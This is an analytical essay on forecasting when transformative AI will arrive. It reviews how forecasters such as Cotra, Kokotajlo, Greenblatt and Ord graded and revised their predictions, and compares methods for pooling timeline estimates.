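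Cotra, by contrast, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey, as she found when she graded her December 2024 forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She also underestimated revenue. People are usually thought to make the reverse errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. Part of her revenue error may come from the starting figure. The survey gave revenue at the end of 2024 as $4.5 billion, but a friend of hers put it at about $6.4 billion. Her predicted growth, applied to the higher figure, would have given a forecast of $24 billion, about a fifth too low.

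In January 2026 she forecast ten concrete achievements for the year, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
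| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: possible this year |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The surprise looks smaller against her own probabilities. If each task's chance of being achieved was constant through the year, she should have expected 3.7 of the ten by mid-August, and on a generous count AI had achieved four. AI was clearly ahead of schedule in mathematics, but had hardly begun the harder half of logistics, which is closest to ordinary work. Cotra also chose tasks that are easy to specify, which she acknowledges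 tend to be easier for AI.

Her forecast of METR's time horizon failed more clearly. She had expected it to reach 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she thought it would exceed 100, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, each of which would take a person more than eight hours.

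*AI 2027* described events month by month, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, could compare its predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, but this varied widely between measures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, while the scenario predicted 13. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a timeline like the scenario's would require. They found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on pace.

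Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but coding uplift was at only 17%. The AI Futures Project replies that the scenario started from too high an estimate of uplift in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of programmers' productivity. By late 2025 they thought uplift had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. That excuses some of the low grade, but it also means they misjudged current uplift when they made the forecast. Uplift matters more than test scores for their argument that AI will soon speed up its own development, so the 17% deserves more weight than it gets in an equal average.

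A longer test is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, discussed in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The essay predicted that the age of AI assistants would begin at the start of 2026. Programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents within weeks of that date. Kokotajlo has conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Five years is a fairly long range for such a forecast, but this is one person's essay, and readers remember it partly because it did well.

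### What short forecasts say about distant dates

None of these tests concerns transformative AI itself. Suppose someone who expected transformative AI in 2060 finds in 2026 that AI has progressed twice as fast as expected for three years. If the cause is temporary, such as a one-off surge in investment, those three years have covered six years of expected progress and the date moves to 2057. If progress continues at double speed, the remaining 31 years shrink to about 15 and the date moves to about 2041. The benchmark scores are the same in both cases, but the right revision depends on why the forecast was wrong, which scores rarely show.

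The errors are also correlated. Someone who underestimated large language models in 2022 would have been wrong about the mathematics, exam and reading benchmarks for the same reason, so three wrong forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

Even the arrival date of TAI will be a weak test of most forecasts. One person might give a 10% chance of TAI by 2036 and another 40%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first person will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 60%, which favours the first by a factor of only 1.5. If it does arrive, the result favours the second by a factor of four. Neither result would show much about whose forecasts for 2060 or 2100 were better.

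Short-term forecasts are still useful for estimating the probability by 2036. Predicting next year's systems requires people to be specific, and repeated errors in one direction are a reason to adjust the next forecast. But Cotra doesn't think early success at her ten tasks requires her to raise her probability of fully automated AI research by the same proportion.

### Revising for the passage of time

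A forecast of TAI by a fixed year should fall as the years pass without it, unless other evidence raises it. If TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the original cumulative probabilities F give a new probability for 2036 of

(F(2036) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026)).

Assuming a constant hazard, Karnofsky's 10% for 2036 falls to the roughly 7% calculated earlier, or to 6.4% if we count from the start of 2021 rather than the end. The same adjustment lowers his 50% for 2060 to 48% and his two thirds for 2100 to 65%.

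The assumption of a constant hazard affects this result. Few people in 2021 expected TAI within five years, and someone might have assigned only one of the ten percentage points to the period before 2027. The formula then gives 9/99, or 9.1%, which is only slightly below 10% because the forecaster already thought TAI was very unlikely in those years.

Someone who started from Karnofsky's minimum and assumed a constant hazard needs other evidence to now give TAI by 2036 a probability above 6% or 7%. Raising the probability from 6.5% (odds of about 1 to 14) to 40% (odds of 2 to 3) requires evidence that is nearly ten times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. To return to 10%, the evidence need only be 1.6 times as likely.

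### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra published a worked example of such a revision in August 2022, two years after her biological anchors report. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She calculated that this change implied that what she had learned was three times as likely if TAI was coming by 2036 as if it was not. She also revised her estimates for other dates.

| Cumulative probability | Year in 2020 | Year in 2022 |
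|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

The reason she considered most important was a change in what the model would have to be able to do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for the model to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could then learn to automate the rest of science. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that make progress ten times as fast would need one year.

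The old and new figures therefore don't forecast quite the same thing. The difference matters little if AI transforms the economy within a year or so of automating AI research, but one commenter doubted that it would. The commenter argued that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had come from applying simple techniques with huge amounts of computation, and that automating the researchers wouldn't supply more computation. If the commenter is right, part of Cotra's ten-year shift comes from using a definition that is easier to meet, rather than from expecting AI to transform the economy sooner.

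Her next reason was that the first AI systems that do AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would need this ability and could learn it only from long, expensive training tasks, and she had seen little evidence since then that such learning was getting cheaper. But AI systems that do AI research can learn from the enormous amount of code that programmers have written. Code records much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a published biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments. Training on short tasks might therefore be enough.

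She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough. Her neural-network anchor with the lowest compute requirement had assumed an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, while a language model needs about one. Training would then take 32 times less compute, a difference of five doublings. Her original inputs had affordable effective compute doubling 1.3 times a year, so the change moves this anchor's estimate almost four years earlier.

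Several smaller reasons pointed the same way:

- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the same growth rate, correcting this brings every affordability date forward by about two and a half years, until spending reaches its limit.
- She had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. If AI became profitable, investment in both would grow, and AI might also do some of the research.
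- She had given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, and two more years had passed without a serious failure. If those methods were doomed but had only a 20% chance of visibly failing in that time, the absence of failure raises 80% to 83%.
- Scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She wasn't sure how much this should count.

But companies had made less money from language models than she expected. The Chinchilla result also suggested that larger models need more data than she had assumed, with data growing in proportion to a model's size N instead of N^0.8. If both rules give the same amount of data for GPT-3, a model 10,000 times as large needs 6.3 times as much data under the new rule as under the old one, which delays the training run by about two years.

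A commenter found this absurd, since Chinchilla showed how to train models with less compute. The old method still worked, so a better one couldn't make any goal harder to reach. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model's size is fixed in advance by comparison with the brain. If the goal is a certain level of ability, a smaller model trained on more data may reach it sooner. The objection seems right, and it shows how an assumption in a forecast can cause an advance in AI to push the predicted date later.

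Readers also criticised the shape of her new timeline. The probability of TAI rises by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040, or 3.75 a year, but by only 10 points over the following decade, or one a year. The hazard rate, which is the chance of TAI arriving in a given year if it has not already arrived, falls from 6.3% before 2040 to 2.2% afterwards. One reader thought that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, the chance of it arriving in the next ten years should be well above the 20% this timeline implies.

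Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low level and couldn't do so forever. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model and would find it hard to spend more. The reader agreed that growth would slow but pointed out that nobody knew it would slow in 2040. Allowing for several possible dates gives a gentler decline. The reader's answer is convincing, and spending has since risen so fast that the slowdown may well come around 2030.

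Her 10% for 2026 was probably too high as well. It implied a higher probability per year before 2026 than in the four years after, and she told a commenter that she was tempted to move the 10% to 2027 or 2028. If she keeps it at 2026 and TAI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, her 35% for 2036 falls to 28%, a drop of seven points, compared with three or four for Karnofsky.

She acknowledged pressures unrelated to the evidence. A large revision would make her earlier report look worse, which tempted her to change her forecast too little. On the other hand, most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. Forecasters can't measure such pressures, so they are hard to correct for.

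### Revisions in 2026

New evidence should change a forecast only as far as it is surprising. Wiblin followed this rule when he reviewed the first half of 2026. METR's time horizon had kept doubling every four months, which impressed him but didn't change his forecast because he had expected it. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and revenue had grown faster than almost anyone predicted, but AI remained poor at messy work. Overall, he moved his expected date for AGI about one year earlier. In January, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him, but by July he could imagine it and found it plausible in 2028.

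Greenblatt made a larger change in the spring, when he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30% in a post for Redwood Research. A change of that size requires evidence that is a little over twice as likely if full automation is coming by then as if it isn't. His main reason was AI's success at huge software tasks that are easy to check. He also expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, having earlier expected it to be slower. But he thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its other abilities, and he had watched it do "a lot of stupid stuff" while trying to automate research projects.

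A commenter argued that these software tasks are less impressive than their length suggests, because a large team of people could do them in short pieces, each person knowing little about the whole. Cotra had drawn a more alarming conclusion from a similar idea in March. She reasoned that few projects are intrinsically a year long, so AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing up the work. She doubted this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. Still, the argument made her more comfortable with the 10% chance she had given in January to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026.

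Even when so many people have revised in the same direction, a consistent forecaster can't expect their next revision to raise or lower their probability on average. Someone who gives TAI by 2036 a 35% chance may think next year's evidence is equally likely to raise this to 50% or lower it to 20%, because the average is still 35%. If they expected the average to be 45%, they should say 45% now. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters have been too slow to revise, though a few surprises that affected everyone at once could produce the same pattern.

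In March 2026 Paul Christiano wrote, in a passage that Wiblin quotes, that "we are now around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2021. He must mean that AI has advanced faster than in about nine tenths of the futures he considered likely then, because he goes on to say that a fairly fast takeoff could start very soon and that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends. If he meant instead that he had once given a 90% chance that TAI would arrive before now, its absence would be a reason to expect it later. Faster progress than forecast should surprise one well-calibrated forecaster in ten by this much, so it doesn't discredit his earlier method.

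His other claim matters more for 2036. He wrote that there are no longer strong quantitative signs that TAI *isn't* coming soon, and Cotra had similarly said that she could find no solid trend to rule out automated AI research within the year. Losing such evidence should raise the probability of TAI in the next few years, but only to what it would have been without that evidence. Raising it further requires positive evidence that TAI is near.

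## Combining the estimates into one distribution

Karnofsky supported the three probabilities he gave in 2021 with a table summarising the evidence. Two of its rows give estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. The others concern the burden of proof, meaning how strong the evidence for transformative AI needs to be.

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
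| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson's prior (burden of proof) | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky's conclusion** | **Over 10%** | **About 50%** | **About two thirds** |

The remaining rows cover economic growth, the record of earlier AI forecasts, and the doubt that any given century would be the most important. None of them gives a probability for these dates. Karnofsky calls his three figures an "overall conclusion" and provides no formula or weights. His figure for 2100 is lower than both estimates of arrival, so he must have lowered it because of the burden of proof.

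*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022) judged the figures reasonable but asked Karnofsky to explain how he had weighted his sources. It also fitted smooth curves to the sources' probabilities for 2036 and 2100, and none of the curves gave more than 42% by 2060, compared with Karnofsky's 50%. The curves are probably too low for that year, since the one for biological anchors reaches only about 40% by 2060, although Cotra's own median was around 2050.

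### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The simplest explicit method is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results:

O = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × (p₃/(1 − p₃))^w₃.

The combined probability is then O/(1 + O).

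For 2036, the prior gives a probability of 8%, biological anchors 15% and the 2016 survey 20%. With equal weights, the average is 14.3%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.087, 0.176 and 0.25) is 0.157, which is a probability of 13.5%. For 2100, the three estimates are 20%, 80% and 70%. Their average is 56.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 57.0%.

The next table shows the combined probabilities under different weights. Each cell gives the plain average first and the geometric mean of odds second. The 2060 column uses 55% for biological anchors, interpolated from Karnofsky's table.

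| Weight on prior / anchors / survey | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 10%, 9% | 21%, 18% | 31%, 29% |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 13%, 12% | 33%, 29% | 48%, 47% |
| Equal | 14%, 14% | 39%, 36% | 57%, 57% |
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 17%, 16% | 49%, 48% | 70%, 70% |

The method of combining the estimates changes no figure by more than four points, while the weights move the probability for 2100 from about 30% to 70%. The weights matter less for 2036 because the three inputs are close together. The last row is close to Karnofsky's conclusion, so he reasoned roughly as if he gave the prior a tenth of the weight.

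Uncertainty within a single estimate can affect the average as much as the choice of weights. Cotra thought that anything from about 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*. Replacing her 15% with 2% lowers the equal-weight average from 14% to 10%, while replacing it with 45% raises the average to 24%.

The choice of method matters when one input is extreme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their strict version of AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043, which implies at most 0.4% by 2036. Adding 0.4% as a fourth, equally weighted input lowers the plain average to 11% and the geometric mean of odds to 6%. With 0.04% instead, the average would still be 11%, but the geometric mean would fall to 3%.

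The plain average suits rival models of which only one can be right, because if each weight is the chance that a model's assumptions hold, the average follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have each considered all the evidence, and tests on resolved questions have tended to favour it slightly. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to its popularity with the example of two experts who say 10% and 1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but someone who thinks one of the experts is right and has no idea which should say 5.5%, the plain average.

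Neither method suits Davidson's prior well, because it deliberately excludes the evidence in the other two inputs. Averaging treats the prior as a competing forecast, when it should be the starting point for revision. Davidson's 20% by 2100 means odds of 1 to 4, and Karnofsky's two thirds means odds of 2 to 1. To justify that revision, the remaining evidence has to be eight times as likely if TAI arrives this century as if it doesn't. For 2060, the ratio is nearly seven. Karnofsky used the prior as a burden of proof, which is closer to revising it than averaging would be, though he never estimated how strong the other evidence was.

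### Estimates that share a source

Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds evidence that is three times as likely if TAI is near, and raises their estimate to 25%. If they found unrelated evidence, someone who knew about both pieces should multiply the starting odds by nine, which gives 50%. If they read the same article, the answer is 25%. Both pooling methods give 25% either way, because you can't tell from the two probabilities how much evidence they are based on.

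Averaging estimates improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. If N equally good estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, the average of ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is less accurate than the average of two independent forecasts.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it must be substantial. Davidson and Cotra worked for the same organisation and relied on the same OpenAI study of algorithmic progress. The red team pointed out that six of the nine reports and essays linked in Karnofsky's table came from Open Philanthropy. The 2016 survey is the most independent of the three inputs because it came before both reports.

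Forecasters also copy one another, which can distort a plain average. If ten people say 30% because Cotra does, and one person independently says 10%, the average of all eleven is 28%, while the average of the two separate opinions is 20%. *Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey from October 2022 in which 91 users of two online forums said whose views on timelines they deferred to. They named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Anyone could take part, so the results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

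*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people state where their numbers come from, for instance if they put their own inputs into Cotra's model. Readers could then count a forecast made that way mostly as a variant of hers.

### Epoch AI's weights

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) uses both pooling methods. It combines five models with the arithmetic mean and five judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted the models by how likely their assumptions were to be essentially right, and the forecasts by how well calibrated they thought each forecaster was.

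| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's prior | 28% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| **Models combined** | | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus | 23% | 29% | 63% | 83% |
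| Cotra (2022) | 17% | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 8% | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| **Judgements combined** | | **25%** | **57%** | **88%** |

Three of the models are new here. The phase-transition model counts how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to a much faster way of producing things, and uses that to estimate when the next shift is due. The insights model starts with a guess at the fraction of necessary discoveries already made and assumes the rest will come at the steady pace observed since 1945. The last model estimates when a whole human brain will be simulated, which would need enough computing power, money, detailed scans and neuroscience. It treats these as independent, although better scans would probably speed up the neuroscience.

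The average weights combine very different views from staff at one small research organisation. Individual weights on biological anchors, one of the five models, ranged from 14% to 83%. Applying the weights of the staff member who trusted that model least to the models' figures for 2100 gives a probability of 33%, about half the 68% obtained with the weights of the one who trusted it most.

Wynroe and colleagues warn that the combined dates are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method. The median year is especially unstable because the models' combined probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100. A change of four points therefore moves the median of 2089 by about seven years.

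Some of the individual figures also come from fitted curves. Karnofsky, for example, published no estimate for 2030. His 24% for that year comes from a curve that Wynroe and his co-authors fitted to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100, ignoring his figure for 2036. It is more than twice the minimum he gave for 2036.

The judgements also do not independently confirm the models. Cotra derived her 2022 forecast from her own model, and Karnofsky relied heavily on the same model. Together, those two forecasts have 29% of the weight in the second group.

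### The sources at the same three dates

The next table lists the main forecasts at Karnofsky's three dates. Unmarked figures are as published. The letter c marks a figure read from a curve or taken from a fitted one, and i marks one interpolated or projected with a constant yearly hazard. "Over" and "under" give limits set by the nearest published date. A dash means the published figures don't allow a useful estimate.

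| Source | Community | Milestone | 2036 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Grant-maker's staff | Training run affordable | 15% | 55–60% i | About 80% |
| Roodman, 2020 | Grant-maker's staff | Growth above 30% | 18% i | 83% i | Over 90% |
| Davidson's prior, 2021 | Grant-maker's staff | AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Davidson on growth, 2021 | Grant-maker's staff | Growth above 30% | – | – | About 30% |
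| Karnofsky, 2021 | Grant-maker's staff | TAI | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |
| Cotra, 2022 | Grant-maker's staff | TAI | 35% | Over 60% | 97% c |
| Epoch AI, models, 2023 | Research organisation | TAI or AGI | 14% i | 33% i | 54% |
| Epoch AI, judgements, 2023 | Research organisation | TAI or AGI | 37% i | 67% i | 88% |
| Grace's survey, 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI | 20% c | 50% c | 70% c |
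| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | HLMI | 37% i | 75% i | Under 95% i |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 11% i | 29% i | 51% i |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI | 7% i | 37% i | 75% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts on several risks | Bostrom affirms AGI | 18% i | 58% i | 85% |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Expert panel | AGI | Under 20% | 54% i | 80% |
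| Metaculus, October 2025 | Website users | First general AI | 59% i | Over 75% | Over 75% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Forecasting team | AGI by a hard Turing test | 40% i | 69% i | 89% c |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Individual forecasters | AGI at $25 an hour, in wide use | Under 0.4% | – | – |
| Erdil, 2025 | Individual forecaster | Remote work automated | Over 30% | 70% i | – |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Individual forecaster | AI equal to top experts | 76% c | Over 76% | Over 90% |
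| Ord, March 2026 | Individual forecaster | AI able to take over, progress doubled | 43% i | 67% i | 84% i |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how the milestones are defined. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024 gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2060 and full automation of labour 29%, so the wording alone produced a gap of 46 points. Davidson gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100 and explosive growth 30%, the reverse of the order one would expect if AI is the most likely cause of such growth. But he used no evidence about actual AI systems for the 20%, while the 30% was his best guess with everything considered.

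When people forecast the same event at the same time and give different answers, they must disagree about the world. The tournament's superforecasters and experts answered the same question about Bostrom, and their probabilities for 2060 differed by 21 percentage points. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years until the automation of remote jobs.

Definitions can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel either. His definition requires AI to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the panel's requires it to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in each office job. His event is harder in that respect, yet he gave it a 76% chance by January 2037, while the panel's experts gave theirs under 20% by the same date. The panel also requires the system to be for sale at a limited price, but that could hardly account for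 a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

Anyone who pools forecasts has to match their milestones first. In *My attempt to think about AI timelines*, a forecaster combined several outside sources into one set of dates. In the comments, the forecaster decided to move the dates at least a little later after realising that the sources might have defined AGI differently.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

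In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Smart and well-informed people from several fields have disagreed for years about when TAI will arrive. To hold a narrow range of dates, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of your peers see the matter more clearly than you do, although between equals that happens half the time. He adds that many of these people have broad distributions themselves.

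Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026. He puts about a 20% probability on the first five years. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he kept the same median and interval.

A distribution this wide can make people seem to disagree more than they do. Someone worried about AI may stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while someone more cautious may reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements are true under his distribution.

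Ord finds the same overlap in the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. All three have an early peak and a long tail, though over very different lengths of time, and he thinks mixing them is a reasonable choice. If each forecast is roughly approximated by a constant hazard, an equal mixture gives 53% by 2036, 78% by 2060 and 91% by 2100. Its median is about 2035, and its 80% interval runs from roughly 1 to 74 years. The mixture is nearly as wide as Ord's own distribution.

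Whether disagreement calls for a wide distribution depends on how you pool the estimates. If one of two peers expects TAI around 2030 and the other around 2046, each with a standard deviation of two years, a plain average of their distributions has a standard deviation of about eight years and two peaks with almost no probability between them. The geometric mean of odds, applied year by year, instead produces a narrow distribution centred on 2038, a date both consider nearly impossible.

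Ord's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that one of the peers may be right and the other wrong. This assumption seems correct for Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about whether AI research can speed up sharply before the rest of the economy does. A compromise between their views would describe a world that neither thinks likely. The assumption is less clearly correct for people who differ only in how they weigh the same benchmarks, and averaging their odds may be better in that case.

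They may also not be peers. Replying to the Forethought essay on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said that deferring to other experts would make his distribution slightly wider and its median slightly later. Deferring so little is reasonable if he has evidence or arguments that the others haven't considered, but each side in a long dispute tends to think it does. Ord's argument is strongest for people who can't judge the arguments themselves.

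Another commenter thought that Ord's three examples of transformative AI (a possible takeover, mass unemployment and faster technological progress) might happen years apart, and would have drawn a separate distribution for each. Ord's published distribution requires both the ability to take over and the doubling of progress, so it describes the later of those two events. If they are far apart, the earlier one should have a median before 2038.

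The combined distribution may also need to be wider than the experts' disagreement suggests, because forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, and no method of pooling reveals this. AI researchers' combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that "long" timelines have become very short. Some people now call 10 to 20 years a long timeline, though it used to count as short. A new surprise could shift everyone's forecasts again, in either direction.

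### Acting without an expert consensus

No established field studies when TAI will arrive. Karnofsky points out that the question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and that no job or credential covers all of it. He compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the subject, but building a technology takes different skills from predicting its future.

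He sympathises with sceptics who find the discussion "small, homogeneous and insular" and suspect that clever people are telling themselves a story about their own importance. He agrees with them about the community but rejects their conclusion that everyone should wait for hundreds or thousands of experts to reach a consensus like the one on climate change.

His first reason is that there may not be time. He imagines TAI arriving like a slower COVID-19 pandemic, with warning signs that are visible to anyone who looks but too unfamiliar for institutions to act on. This is a good reason to prepare if the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible harm, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable.

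He also thinks taking the claim seriously is the best way to find out whether it is wrong, because prominent claims attract critics. Open Philanthropy had already sought out critics. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's work on growth, and Carlsmith held more than 20 conversations with experts about the brain. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's model or the history of past forecasts. Later critics found serious errors, especially in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, but correcting that one made TAI look nearer. The red team warned that publicising early dates could encourage companies or governments to race.

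Karnofsky's last reason is that someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important truth. He accepts some risk of self-delusion to avoid this. But any group with an alarming theory could make the same argument. He answers that people should first look as hard as they reasonably can for a flaw, though a group that has deceived itself will usually believe it has already looked that hard.

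Outsiders' forecasts are a better test of whether insularity has distorted the numbers. LEAP's experts include economists, computer scientists and industry staff with no obvious stake in Karnofsky's conclusion, although some of the panel surely belongs to the community he describes. They give AGI about the same probability by 2060 as he gives TAI, and a higher one by 2100. They disagree with him much more about the economy. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expect growth far below the 100% a year he thinks possible. So if insularity has misled the community, its errors are more likely to be about AI's effect on the economy than about when AGI will arrive.
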